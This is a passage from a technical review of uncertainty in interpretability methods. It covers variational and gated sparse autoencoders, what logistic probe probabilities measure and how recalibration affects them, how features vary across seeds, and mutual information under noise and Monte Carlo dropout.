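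In a real dictionary the ranking is far closer. In one trained Top-K SAE, the median gap between the 256th and 257th scores was 0.0001. The smallest σ that the variational code allows is about 0.05, hundreds of times as large. Baker and Li ran the same tokens twice through one trained variational SAE and measured the overlap between the two sets of selected features. They used the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random choices. In other words, two passes shared about 50 of their 256 features, when chance alone would give 32. About a quarter of the selected features had μ = 0, so only noise had put them there. (This SAE started training with less noise than some others, and its kind explained 0.471 of the variance.)

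With JumpReLU's separate thresholds, noise in one score can't push out another feature. Baker and Li varied the initial noise for both designs:

| Initial σ | Top-K: variance explained | Top-K: overlap between passes | JumpReLU: active features | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: overlap between passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0.900 | 1 | 270 | 0.921 | 1 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.785 | 0.709 |
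| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.635 | 0.553 |
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.340 | 0.263 |

For Top-K, reconstruction and overlap fall together as the noise grows. JumpReLU selects features much more consistently, but heavy noise disrupts its control of sparsity. The target was 256 active features, but only 122 were active at the highest noise level, because noise pushed scores below the thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At noise levels where the count was close to the target, overlap stayed near 0.71 while variance explained rose from 0.679 to 0.785 as the noise fell. Unstable selection therefore can't explain those differences in reconstruction. Noise in the values of the selected features is a more likely cause.

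These results come from one small model, one layer and one dictionary size. The value of k is also high, since 256 active features is half the number of dimensions in the activation. With 30 active features, the gap at the cutoff would probably be wider and the noise less destructive, though the gap would have to grow about 500-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.05, to match the noise.

### Using the variance as a switch

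Lu and colleagues also sample the code, but in their design, VAEase, the encoder's σ selects the active entries. They start from a weakness of plain VAEs. An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, so the entries that a VAE doesn't need fill up with noise, which the decoder has to keep out of the reconstruction. With a linear decoder, an entry whose direction is w adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error. When σ is 1, the decoder can remove this error only by shrinking w to zero. But w is the same for every input, so an entry that some inputs don't need tends to disappear for all of them. The VAE ends up with the same active entries for every input, but a dictionary needs, for example, a river feature that is active in only some sentences.

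VAEase changes one step. Before decoding, it multiplies each entry by 1 − σ:

z̃ = (1 − σ)z

Suppose the river entry has μ = 1.4 and σ = 0.05. The decoder receives the sampled value scaled by 1 − σ, which has mean 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 and standard deviation of about 0.05. If the French entry has μ = 0 and σ = 0.98, the decoder receives a value with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 0.02. The noise reaching the decoder has variance σ²(1 − σ)², which is zero at σ = 0 and σ = 1 and largest at σ = 0.5. Because the French entry adds so little noise here, the decoder can keep a direction for French and use it for other inputs that require it.

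The KL term produces the sparsity. It is 3.48 nats for the river entry and would still be 2.74 nats if μ were 0.7 instead of 1.4, because most of it comes from the small σ. The term therefore acts largely as a fixed penalty on each active entry, which is closer to what sparsity requires than an L2 penalty is.

Lu and colleagues tested VAEase on artificial data from three flat subspaces, each with four dimensions, so the right number of active entries was four for every point. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 for the three subspaces. A plain VAE used 13 for each, close to the total of 12 for all three, as expected from the argument about fixed sets. A Top-K SAE used 10, 10 and 7 even with k = 4, because it chose different entries for different points in the same subspace.

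They then trained the models on 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model:

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average number of active entries |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Plain VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |

VAEase had both the lowest error and the sparsest code. However, each model had only 300 entries for these 512 dimensions, so the comparison didn't test VAEase as a large dictionary. Lu and colleagues also didn't examine what the entries meant, which they considered out of scope.

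VAEase's success is compatible with Baker and Li's failure. In Baker and Li's model, the noise affects how features are ranked, so it can replace one feature with another, and σ can't fall below 0.05. VAEase has no ranking, and its training can shrink σ towards zero for the entries in use. The results suggest that sampling can help train a sparse code when the encoder can reduce the noise to near zero, but neither paper tries VAEase with thousands of features.

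VAEase is also barely random at the ideal solution. Lu and colleagues prove that as γ approaches zero, σ approaches either 0 or 1 for almost every input, so the decoder receives nearly the same code on every pass. The noise matters mainly during training, where it can smooth away poor solutions. Training tends to eliminate intermediate values of σ, which might otherwise be read as uncertainty about whether a feature is present.

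### Random gates

Baker and Li suggest moving the noise into the decision about whether a feature is active. A random gate does this with a number s between 0 and 1 that multiplies the feature's value. The formula for one such gate, the binary Concrete or Gumbel-Softmax gate, appears in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which uses it to prune another kind of network:

s = logistic((log(u/(1 − u)) + α) / τ)

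Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and logistic(t) is 1/(1 + e^−t). α is the log odds that the gate is more than half open, so at α = 0.41 this happens in 60% of draws. Lowering the temperature τ pushes s toward 0 or 1. With α = 0.41 and u = 0.3, s is 0.39 at τ = 1 and 0.01 at τ = 0.1. The formula is smooth in α, so gradients can pass through it. A variant stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts it off at 0 and 1, which lets the gate close completely.

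This randomness can fade wherever the evidence is clear, unlike Gaussian noise with a minimum size. For example, when α is 6, the gate is less than half open in only about one draw in 400.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) combine such gates with Top-K in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*. One aim is to help features that never make the top k and so receive almost no gradient, because random gates sometimes let them through. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, Li and colleagues report that their method uses more features than their baselines and achieves a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction when few features are active. They also report that a feature's value correlates better with confidence that the feature is present.

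That last result comes closest to turning a feature's value into a probability, but a correlation doesn't show that the values are calibrated. Values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 could rank three cases correctly even if the true frequencies were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6.

### Probabilistic arguments for deterministic codes

Some dictionaries start from a probability model but don't sample at all. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use a spike-and-slab prior in *Structuring Sparsity*. Under this prior, a feature is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike), and otherwise takes a value spread evenly over some range (the slab). Fel and colleagues apply it to blocks of directions, so that one block can hold a whole curve or surface. They show that the most probable code is the one that minimises

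½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where λ = γ log(V(1 − π)/π), and V is the length, area or volume of the slab.

For a block with one direction, suppose π = 0.01, the slab runs from −2 to 2 and γ = 0.01. Then V is 4 and λ is 0.06. Activating a feature of strength f reduces the first term by f²/2, so the most probable code includes the feature if f is above about 0.35. The Bayesian argument therefore leads to a fixed threshold, much like JumpReLU's.

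The most probable code also leaves out most of the posterior. In this example, Bayes' rule gives the feature a 65% probability of being present when f = 0.4 and a 99% probability when f = 0.5. The code includes the feature in both cases but doesn't record how probable it is.

Finding the best combination of blocks exactly is usually infeasible, so Fel and colleagues train encoders that approximate it in one deterministic pass. On artificial data made by summing points from known curves and surfaces, their dictionaries recovered 93–97% of each component's variance, compared with 53% for a Top-K SAE. This success comes from grouping the directions, not from sampling. Sampling with a spike-and-slab prior may be harder, since *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs*, a report on Baker's experiments, lists it among the priors that failed.

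Even an ordinary SAE's deterministic code can be the best guess under a probability model, and the choice of model affects how researchers interpret the code. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE training objective by looking for the most probable code under a model in which each input mixes several themes. They conclude that SAE features are components of a theme rather than directions for steering. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) derives another objective from a prior that favours coefficients near zero.

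### Whose posterior is it?

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats concept extraction as fitting a generative model to activations. This model has a distribution over concept codes and a rule that turns codes into activations. SAEs are a special case with sparse codes and a linear rule. The researcher chooses the generative model, so any posterior over its codes depends on that choice.

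The point is easiest to see in a method that calculates the posterior directly. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of up to 32,000 regions. Each region is a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and ten main directions of variation. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an activation x came from region k:

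P(k | x) = πₖ P(x | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ P(x | j)

Here πₖ is the share of activations in region k, and P(x | k) is the density of that region's cloud at x. The same activation always gives the same probabilities.

Steering towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE features. On a scale that combines relevance to the concept with fluency, its median score was about twice as high on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama. On Gemma, the regions also isolated information about a city's continent better than SAEs did (85.7% against 71.7%).

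But P(k | x) is the probability that an activation belongs to region k of the researcher's map of activation space, which need not match any probability the network represents. Suppose the network represents even odds between the two senses of "bank" with a distinctive activation, and one region covers ambiguous uses of the word. The activation may belong to that region with 99% probability, even though it represents each sense as 50% likely. Conversely, an activation that unambiguously represents the river sense could lie on the border between a region for rivers and one for landscapes, with a 50% probability of belonging to each.

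The probabilities can also be extreme for purely statistical reasons. If each of 2,000 dimensions favours one region by only 0.01 in log density, the total is 20 and the odds are nearly 500 million to one. These odds depend on the shape assumed for each region's distribution.

The same applies to a VAE. In the thermometer example, γ was the variance of a physical error. Activations are recorded almost exactly, so they have no comparable error, and γ instead stands for whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct. Raising γ from 4 to 12 in the thermometer example increases the posterior variance from 2 to 3. A similar change to a VAE's settings would widen its posterior over codes without altering the language model.

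σ measures uncertainty about the code assuming the decoder is right, so it leaves out the researcher's uncertainty about the decoder itself. If a second training run produced a different dictionary, both encoders could still output a tiny σ for every active feature.

Baker and Li, Lu and colleagues, and Shafran and colleagues evaluate their methods by reconstruction, sparsity, steering and similar measures. None compares the probabilities in the dictionary with a posterior that the network should compute. The small networks trained on hidden Markov models would allow that comparison, because their correct posteriors are known. But there is little reason to expect the encoder's σ to represent those posteriors. If an activation encodes log odds of 0.4 for the river sense, a good variational encoder should output a mean of 0.4 with a small σ, and an ordinary SAE could find the same number.

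## What a probe's score measures, and how sure the analyst can be

Interpretability researchers rarely get probabilities from variational dictionaries. They get them far more often from logistic probes, which are linear probes whose last step turns a score into a number between 0 and 1.

### From a score to a probability

A logistic probe has a weight for each entry of the activation h, plus a constant b. Its score and output are

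s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The score is the log odds that the probe assigns to a label such as "river". A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.4 means 0.60 and a score of 4 means 0.98.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for each river sentence and −log(1 − p) for each of the others. If many sentences had the same activation and six in ten of them were about rivers, the best output for that activation would be 0.6. So p estimates how often the label "river" goes with similar activations in the collection the researcher assembled, and nothing in the training refers to a probability inside the network.

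The probability, like the value of an SAE feature, depends on the mix of sentences in the collection. Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If only one in five uses of "bank" means a riverside in the text they care about, they should correct such a probe's output of 0.6 to 0.27.

The label determines what a probe's probability refers to. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), probes learn to predict either whether a model's answer is correct or how often it is correct across 50 samples. If a model gets a question right 30 times out of 50, the first kind of label is 0 or 1 and the second is 0.6. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) describes the predicted probability of a correct answer as reflecting the model's confidence, but the two can differ widely. For example, a good correctness probe should give a low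 probability when a model confidently repeats a popular myth.

### When the training data are separable

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on the activations of an image classifier. Each probe learned from 50 images with the concept and 50 without. For every concept, the training data were perfectly separable, meaning a flat boundary could put all 100 images on the correct side.

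A probe's perfect fit to its training examples is little evidence about the network's concepts. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that a boundary separating the two classes always exists when there are fewer examples than dimensions. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore usually fit 100 random labels perfectly.

When a probe can separate the training data perfectly, the data don't determine its probabilities. Suppose every river sentence in the training set lies at +1 along some direction and every other sentence lies at −1. If the probe puts a weight of w on that direction, its average loss is log(1 + e^−w). The loss is 0.31 at w = 1 and 0.00005 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows, so no finite weight minimizes it.

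Regularisation stops this growth by adding a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of (λ/2)w², the loss is smallest where λw = 1/(1 + e^w). A λ of 0.27 gives w = 1, and a λ of 0.0000045 gives w = 10. For a new sentence at 0.4 along the direction, the probe with w = 1 outputs 0.60 and the probe with w = 10 outputs 0.98. These outputs differ only because of the penalty, since both probes have the same training sentences, boundary and accuracy, and are applied to the same activation.

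Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a squared penalty is equivalent to a normal prior over the weights, so the output of 0.60 depends partly on the researcher's prior about probes. They used no penalty themselves, and therefore kept only the direction of the weight vector.

Even a probe's direction can depend on only a few examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, on separable data with fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe converges to the maximum-margin direction as the regularization penalty approaches zero. That direction puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and the other training examples don't affect it.

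High accuracy on new images doesn't show that the probe has found the concept either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images without horses that a horse probe had classified as horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without horses. They did the same for the other concepts. The second probes' training images never contained the concept, yet these probes detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Much of an ordinary probe's score may therefore come from things that tend to appear with the concept.

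### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts a probe's outputs to observed frequencies, using labelled examples that the probe hasn't seen. Platt scaling, one of the methods in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), replaces the score s with a·s + c and fits a and c to these examples. In the example above, the fitted value of a would be ten times smaller for the probe with the larger weight, so both probes would give the same probability. Platt scaling therefore removes the arbitrary scale that the penalty introduced. The constant c can also correct for a different mix of labels.

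In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) asked four open-weight language models whether answers to medical exam questions were correct and trained probes on the activations. On new questions in the same style as the training questions, the probes scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

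The probabilities were much worse than the ranking. Expected calibration error, which groups outputs of similar size and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, was 0.341 across 16 combinations of model and writing style. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations were still above the usual standard of 0.05. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there were too few examples for such a flexible method. The linear probe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) had a smaller error, which Platt scaling cut from 0.141 to 0.072.

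Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change which of two examples scores higher, so it can't repair a bad ranking. When Mishra and colleagues applied their probes to questions from a different medical exam, the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one fell to between 52% and 60%. Recalibration could at best move every output towards the overall share of correct answers, which would make the outputs well calibrated but nearly useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

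Good calibration also doesn't show that the activations are ambiguous. Suppose a probe gives the river sense a probability of 0.6 in each of ten sentences, six clearly about rivers and four clearly about money. The probe is perfectly calibrated on this group, but the network may represent the sense of every sentence unambiguously. For the same reason, when Bigelow and colleagues used isotonic regression to correct a bias in their story probes, they improved the probes' calibration without showing what the activations encode.

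### How much a concept vector varies

Training a probe on a different set of examples produces a different probe. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied this in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* for concept vectors, which are directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen inputs. They kept the concept examples fixed and redrew the random inputs.

The simplest concept vector is the average activation for the concept minus the average for the N random inputs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the random activations, redrawing them gives the vector a total variance of

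trace(Σ) / N

The trace adds up the variances of the individual entries. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as 1/N for logistic probes, under some technical conditions. They found roughly this rate in image, text, tabular and combined image-text models. At this rate, going from 30 random examples to 300 cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

But this covers only the random examples. If the concept set contains 50 photographs of striped objects, a different 50 could give a different vector, no matter how many random images the researcher adds.

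Conclusions drawn from a stable vector can still be unstable. One popular score, TCAV, is the share of inputs in a class for which a small step along the concept vector would raise the model's score for that class. For zebra photographs and the concept "striped", a high share suggests that stripes count towards "zebra". In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs for which the step has almost no effect. TCAV counts an effect of +0.001 fully and ignores one of −0.001, so a tiny error in the vector can change the score. Averaging over several independent runs reduces the variance. They recommend many examples per run for a stable vector, but many runs with fewer examples each for a stable TCAV score.

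The type of probe also affects how much its direction changes with the training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares logistic weights with the difference of averages across 150 probes, each trained five times with a different fifth of the data left out. For the least similar pair of the five versions, the median cosine was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another for the logistic weights, but 0.99 for the difference of averages. Any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their examples, so directions from fully independent sets would probably agree less.

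The steadier direction isn't necessarily the better readout. Logistic weights can learn to cancel interference from other features, which is one reason they don't match the difference of averages. *RAPTOR* (2026) keeps the logistic probe and tunes its penalty on held-out data, partly to make the direction more stable.

### A distribution over probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) builds the analyst's uncertainty into the probe. The method starts with a prior over linear probes and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the labelled examples, rather than fitting one set of weights. The result is a distribution over probes, each of which gives a probability for a new activation. The probes tend to agree on activations near labelled examples, but far from any examples their outputs are as spread out as they were under the prior.

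The method reports three quantities for each activation:

- The judged probability is the average output of the probes.
- Episteme measures how tightly the outputs cluster, so it is low when the probe has seen too little relevant data.
- Alea is the average entropy of the label according to each probe, so it is high when the probes agree that the label could go either way.

A judged probability of 0.6 can arise whether or not the probes agree. If all the probes give 0.6, alea is 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. If six in ten probes give 0.95 and the rest give 0.075, the average is still 0.6, but alea is only 0.23 because each probe is confident, even though they disagree about the answer.

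Wang and colleagues illustrate this with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, and the probe gave a 57% chance that it is, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. They also invented a concept, "blicket", with an olive in a martini glass as an example. The probe gave an olive on a tree a 91% chance of being a blicket, but with an episteme of only 0.49, so the more extreme probability was based on much less knowledge.

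They then tested the method on pictures of coloured shapes, randomly changing positive labels to negative half the time. An ensemble of 100 ordinary probes, each trained on a resampled version of the data, gave extreme probabilities once there were eight or more labelled examples. The Gaussian process probe's outputs centred on 0.5, the correct value. A likely reason for the ensemble's failure is that each ordinary probe could separate the randomly labelled examples perfectly and so become confident.

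Wang and colleagues describe alea as how fuzzy a concept is to the model. But in this test they changed only the labels, not the network, so alea measured how mixed the labels were among similar activations. Ambiguous activations would produce mixed labels, but so would careless labelling or disagreement among labellers about borderline cases such as olives.

### Bayesian regressions between layers

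Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, apply a similar idea to the step from one layer to the next. For each neuron, a Bayesian linear regression uses the previous layer's activations to predict how much the neuron's value changes. They fit one set of regressions on questions the language model answered correctly and another on questions it got wrong. For a new question, they calculate how much more likely the activations are under the "correct" regressions than under the "incorrect" ones. A final regression combines this evidence from many neurons to predict whether the answer is right.

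The variance of a Bayesian regression's prediction for an input x is

xᵀΣₙx + σ²

where Σₙ is the remaining uncertainty about the weights after n examples and σ² is the noise. In one dimension, with x = 1, σ² = 1 and a prior variance of 1, the first term is 1/(n + 1). It falls from 0.25 after three examples to 0.01 after 99, while σ² stays at 1.

σ² represents whatever the regression leaves out, such as nonlinear effects and information that attention brings from other tokens. Like γ in a variational autoencoder, it doesn't measure randomness in the network. A better model of the layer would remove it, but more data wouldn't.

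The Bayesian step, which puts a distribution over the regression weights, also added very little. On multiple-choice questions, the best Bayesian version beat a regression on the raw activations by less than 0.001 in AUROC for each of four language models. AUROC is the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. In Qwen3-8B, both methods scored 0.83, against 0.65 for the model's own token probabilities, so the activations evidently contain useful information about correctness.

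### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders have no labels to resample, but their training starts from random weights, so a researcher can train one again with a different seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear interpretations, so a plausible description of a feature doesn't show that it would reappear with another seed.

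In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction, which barely changed even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features.

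More data reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Some instability probably remained because different dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Similarly, one surveyor might map a flat field by measuring distances north and east, and another by measuring north-east and south-east. Both can locate every point, and no further measurement would show which axes are the real ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces. They also reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Their SAEs found the other 80 reliably, but the features they found in the plane changed from run to run.

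A better method can remove some of the disagreement. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately. On 16 kinds of artificial data, the method recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly. On real vision and language models, its directions and codes agreed more closely across seeds than those of six types of SAE.

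Choi and colleagues also found that, across methods and types of artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies on the same kind of agreement because nobody knows the true concepts in a real network. But the correlation was measured on artificial activations that were sums of a few directions, as the methods assume. If a concept in a real network lies on a curve, two runs could divide it up in the same misleading way.

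### Are uncertainty and correctness the same features?

A correctness probe would be a better guide to a model's confidence if the same features encoded both correctness and confidence. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four answers. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

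The study compared confident correct answers with uncertain correct ones to find features for uncertainty, and with confident wrong ones to find features for incorrectness. In Llama, 700 features were significantly more active only for uncertainty, 255 only for incorrectness and 102 for both.

Patel and colleagues then removed features by setting them to zero. Removing one of the uncertainty features lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while 68% of the incorrectness features they tested had almost no effect. From the features linked to both uncertainty and incorrectness, they selected 55 whose removal, on separate questions, had reduced entropy without hurting accuracy. Removing all 55 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205.

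They conclude that these shared features harm the model's output, but the features may instead have been contributing some justified uncertainty, since removing them left the model badly overconfident. If a distribution has entropy H, its most likely answer has a probability of at least e^−H. An average entropy of 0.205 therefore implies an average top probability of at least 0.81, but the model is right only 63% of the time.

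The groups also depend heavily on how the questions are divided. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median instead of using the outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group, and most of the others moved to the group for both. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. The different effects of removing features are better evidence of a distinction than the feature counts. These effects make it risky to treat a correctness score as the model's confidence, but they don't establish two cleanly separate mechanisms.

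### More labels or clearer text

Suppose a probe gives 0.6 for the river sense of "bank" in some sentence. To find out whether the uncertainty comes from the probe or the activation, a researcher can first retrain the probe on different data and score the same sentence again. The researcher draws several independent sets of 100, 400 and 1,600 labelled sentences, trains and recalibrates a probe on each set, and compares the scores. Variance due to the choice of examples should fall to about a quarter each time the set size quadruples. If the scores settle near 0.95, the original 0.6 came from too few labels. If they settle near 0.6, more labels of the same kind won't help.

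The remaining doubt could still come from the labels or the type of probe, which careful relabelling and a nonlinear probe can test. The choice of test images can also bias the result. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) probed a skin-cancer classifier for a microscope artefact that had never appeared in its training images. As they made the artefact coincide more often with melanoma in the test images, the importance the linear probe measured for it rose, although the classifier hadn't changed. More images from the same collection would only have made this wrong result more precise. Avoiding the error requires a collection in which the artefact and melanoma vary independently.

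The researcher then keeps the probe fixed and changes the sentence. A clue about mud and reeds should move the output towards 1, and a clue about a loan should move it towards 0. The clue has to come before "bank", because in a standard language model the activation at a word can't depend on later words. If the output stays near 0.6 even when the sense is obvious, the probe isn't detecting the sense. If the output moves as it should, and the original sentence still gave 0.6 after the checks on labels and probe, the ambiguity is probably in the activation.

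## Dropout and injected noise

Researchers can make the network itself random by adding noise to its activations or randomly switching off some of its units. The work on probes instead kept the network fixed and varied the labels, the probe or the sentence. One reason to add randomness is that a standard measure of how much information a layer carries about the input gives no useful value without noise. Another is to estimate how far to trust the network's output.

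### Why information needs noise

The measure is mutual information. For an input X and an activation T, it is

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T)

H(X) is the entropy of the input, or how uncertain an observer is before seeing the activation. H(X | T) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

If a network gives each of finitely many inputs a different activation, the activation determines the input, so the mutual information between the two equals H(X). With 4,096 equally likely inputs, it is log 4,096, or 8.3 nats, at every layer and every stage of training.

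With continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a unit's output rises steadily with x. Measuring the output precisely enough to place x within a tenth of its range gives log 10, or 2.3 nats, of information about x. Each tenfold increase in precision adds another 2.3 nats, and because the output is an exact real number, the precision can increase without limit. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) states this result for activation functions whose slope is always positive, such as tanh and the sigmoid. A real computer stores finitely many digits, so its number format limits the mutual information, but that limit does not depend on what the network has learned.

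Language models belong to the finite case, because their prompts have a maximum length and a fixed vocabulary. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost every setting of the weights, a standard transformer gives different prompts different activations at the last token. This holds for the random starting weights and remains true during training. They also compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches, which they defined as distances below 0.000001. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. Their algorithm also recovered 100 test prompts exactly from the activations in a single layer of GPT-2. Since different prompts give different activations both before and after training, the mutual information between prompt and activations is the same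 in an untrained language model as in a trained one.

Some researchers have avoided the problem by dividing each unit's range into bins and calculating the mutual information between the input and the bins. In 2017 this method led to a well-known claim that networks first fit their training data and then compress it, discarding information about the input that they don't need. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the true mutual information in those networks couldn't have changed. With small enough bins, the estimate stayed at 8.3 nats throughout training. They argue that the coarser bins had measured clustering: as the activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, more of them fell into the same bin.

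### Noisy networks

Goldfeld and colleagues remedy this by adding to every hidden unit an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation β. Two activations much closer together than β then become hard to tell apart, so the mutual information falls when activations cluster.

Their simplest example is a single tanh unit with four possible inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other, and β is 0.01. With a weight of 1 and no bias, the outputs before noise are −0.995, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.995. The gaps are at least 23 times β, so an observer can identify the input and the mutual information is log 4, or 1.39 nats. With a weight of 5 and a bias of −10, the first three outputs all lie within 0.0001 of −1, and the noise hides the differences between them. An observer can then tell only which class the input belongs to, so the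 mutual information falls to 0.56 nats. Without noise, the four outputs would still differ and the mutual information would still be 1.39 nats.

The answer depends on β. If β were 0.00001, an observer could again distinguish 1 from −1 and −3, and the same unit would carry 1.04 nats. The amount of information in a layer therefore measures how many inputs it keeps far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise of a stated size.

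Goldfeld and colleagues train the network with the noise in place, so the noise is part of how it works. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network made an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of β = 0.1, 86 at β = 0.2 and 2,200 at β = 0.5. A network trained with dropout made 39.

Dropout is already common, but Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) proved in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that the ordinary binary form doesn't solve the problem. In a layer with 100 units that each stay on with probability 0.9, all of them stay on in about one pass in 38,000, and in that pass the activation determines a continuous input exactly. The information from such passes is infinite, and it remains infinite when weighted by their small probability. However the units are switched on and off, the mutual information is infinite, unless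 the patterns always block the signal, in which case it is zero.

Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit by a random number with mean 1 instead of switching it on or off. Adilova and colleagues proved that this kind of continuous noise makes the mutual information finite, under mild conditions on the inputs and the network. In their experiments, networks with continuous dropout appeared to compress their inputs during training, while estimates from binning gave different results. They don't consider the 2017 claim settled.

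### Monte Carlo dropout

Binary dropout is nevertheless the usual choice for estimating uncertainty. In Monte Carlo dropout, the researcher leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network many times with a new random set of units turned off each time, and records the mean and spread of the outputs.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave this procedure a Bayesian interpretation. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights that lead out of it to zero, so each pass uses a slightly different network. The network's matrix of weights for one layer becomes

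W = M · diag(z)

where M is the trained matrix and each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This defines a distribution q over networks. The exact posterior over networks, given the training data, is too hard to calculate. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, amounts to bringing q as close as possible to the posterior of a particular Bayesian model, a deep Gaussian process. The passes are then samples from an approximate posterior over the weights.

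For a network that predicts a number, the variance of the prediction is the variance between passes plus a constant 1/τ for noise in the data, with

τ = pl² / (2Nλ)

Here N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight penalty and l is a constant that describes the prior.

### Agreement and disagreement between passes

For a network that predicts a label, researchers usually split the uncertainty in two:

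entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of a single pass + mutual information

This mutual information is between the label and the weights, not between the input and an activation. It is high when the passes disagree. Suppose ten passes estimate the probability that "bank" means a riverside. Two very different sets of passes can have a mean of 0.5:

| Ten passes | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy of a pass | Mutual information |
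|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.48, five at 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.001 |
| Five at 0.02, five at 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |

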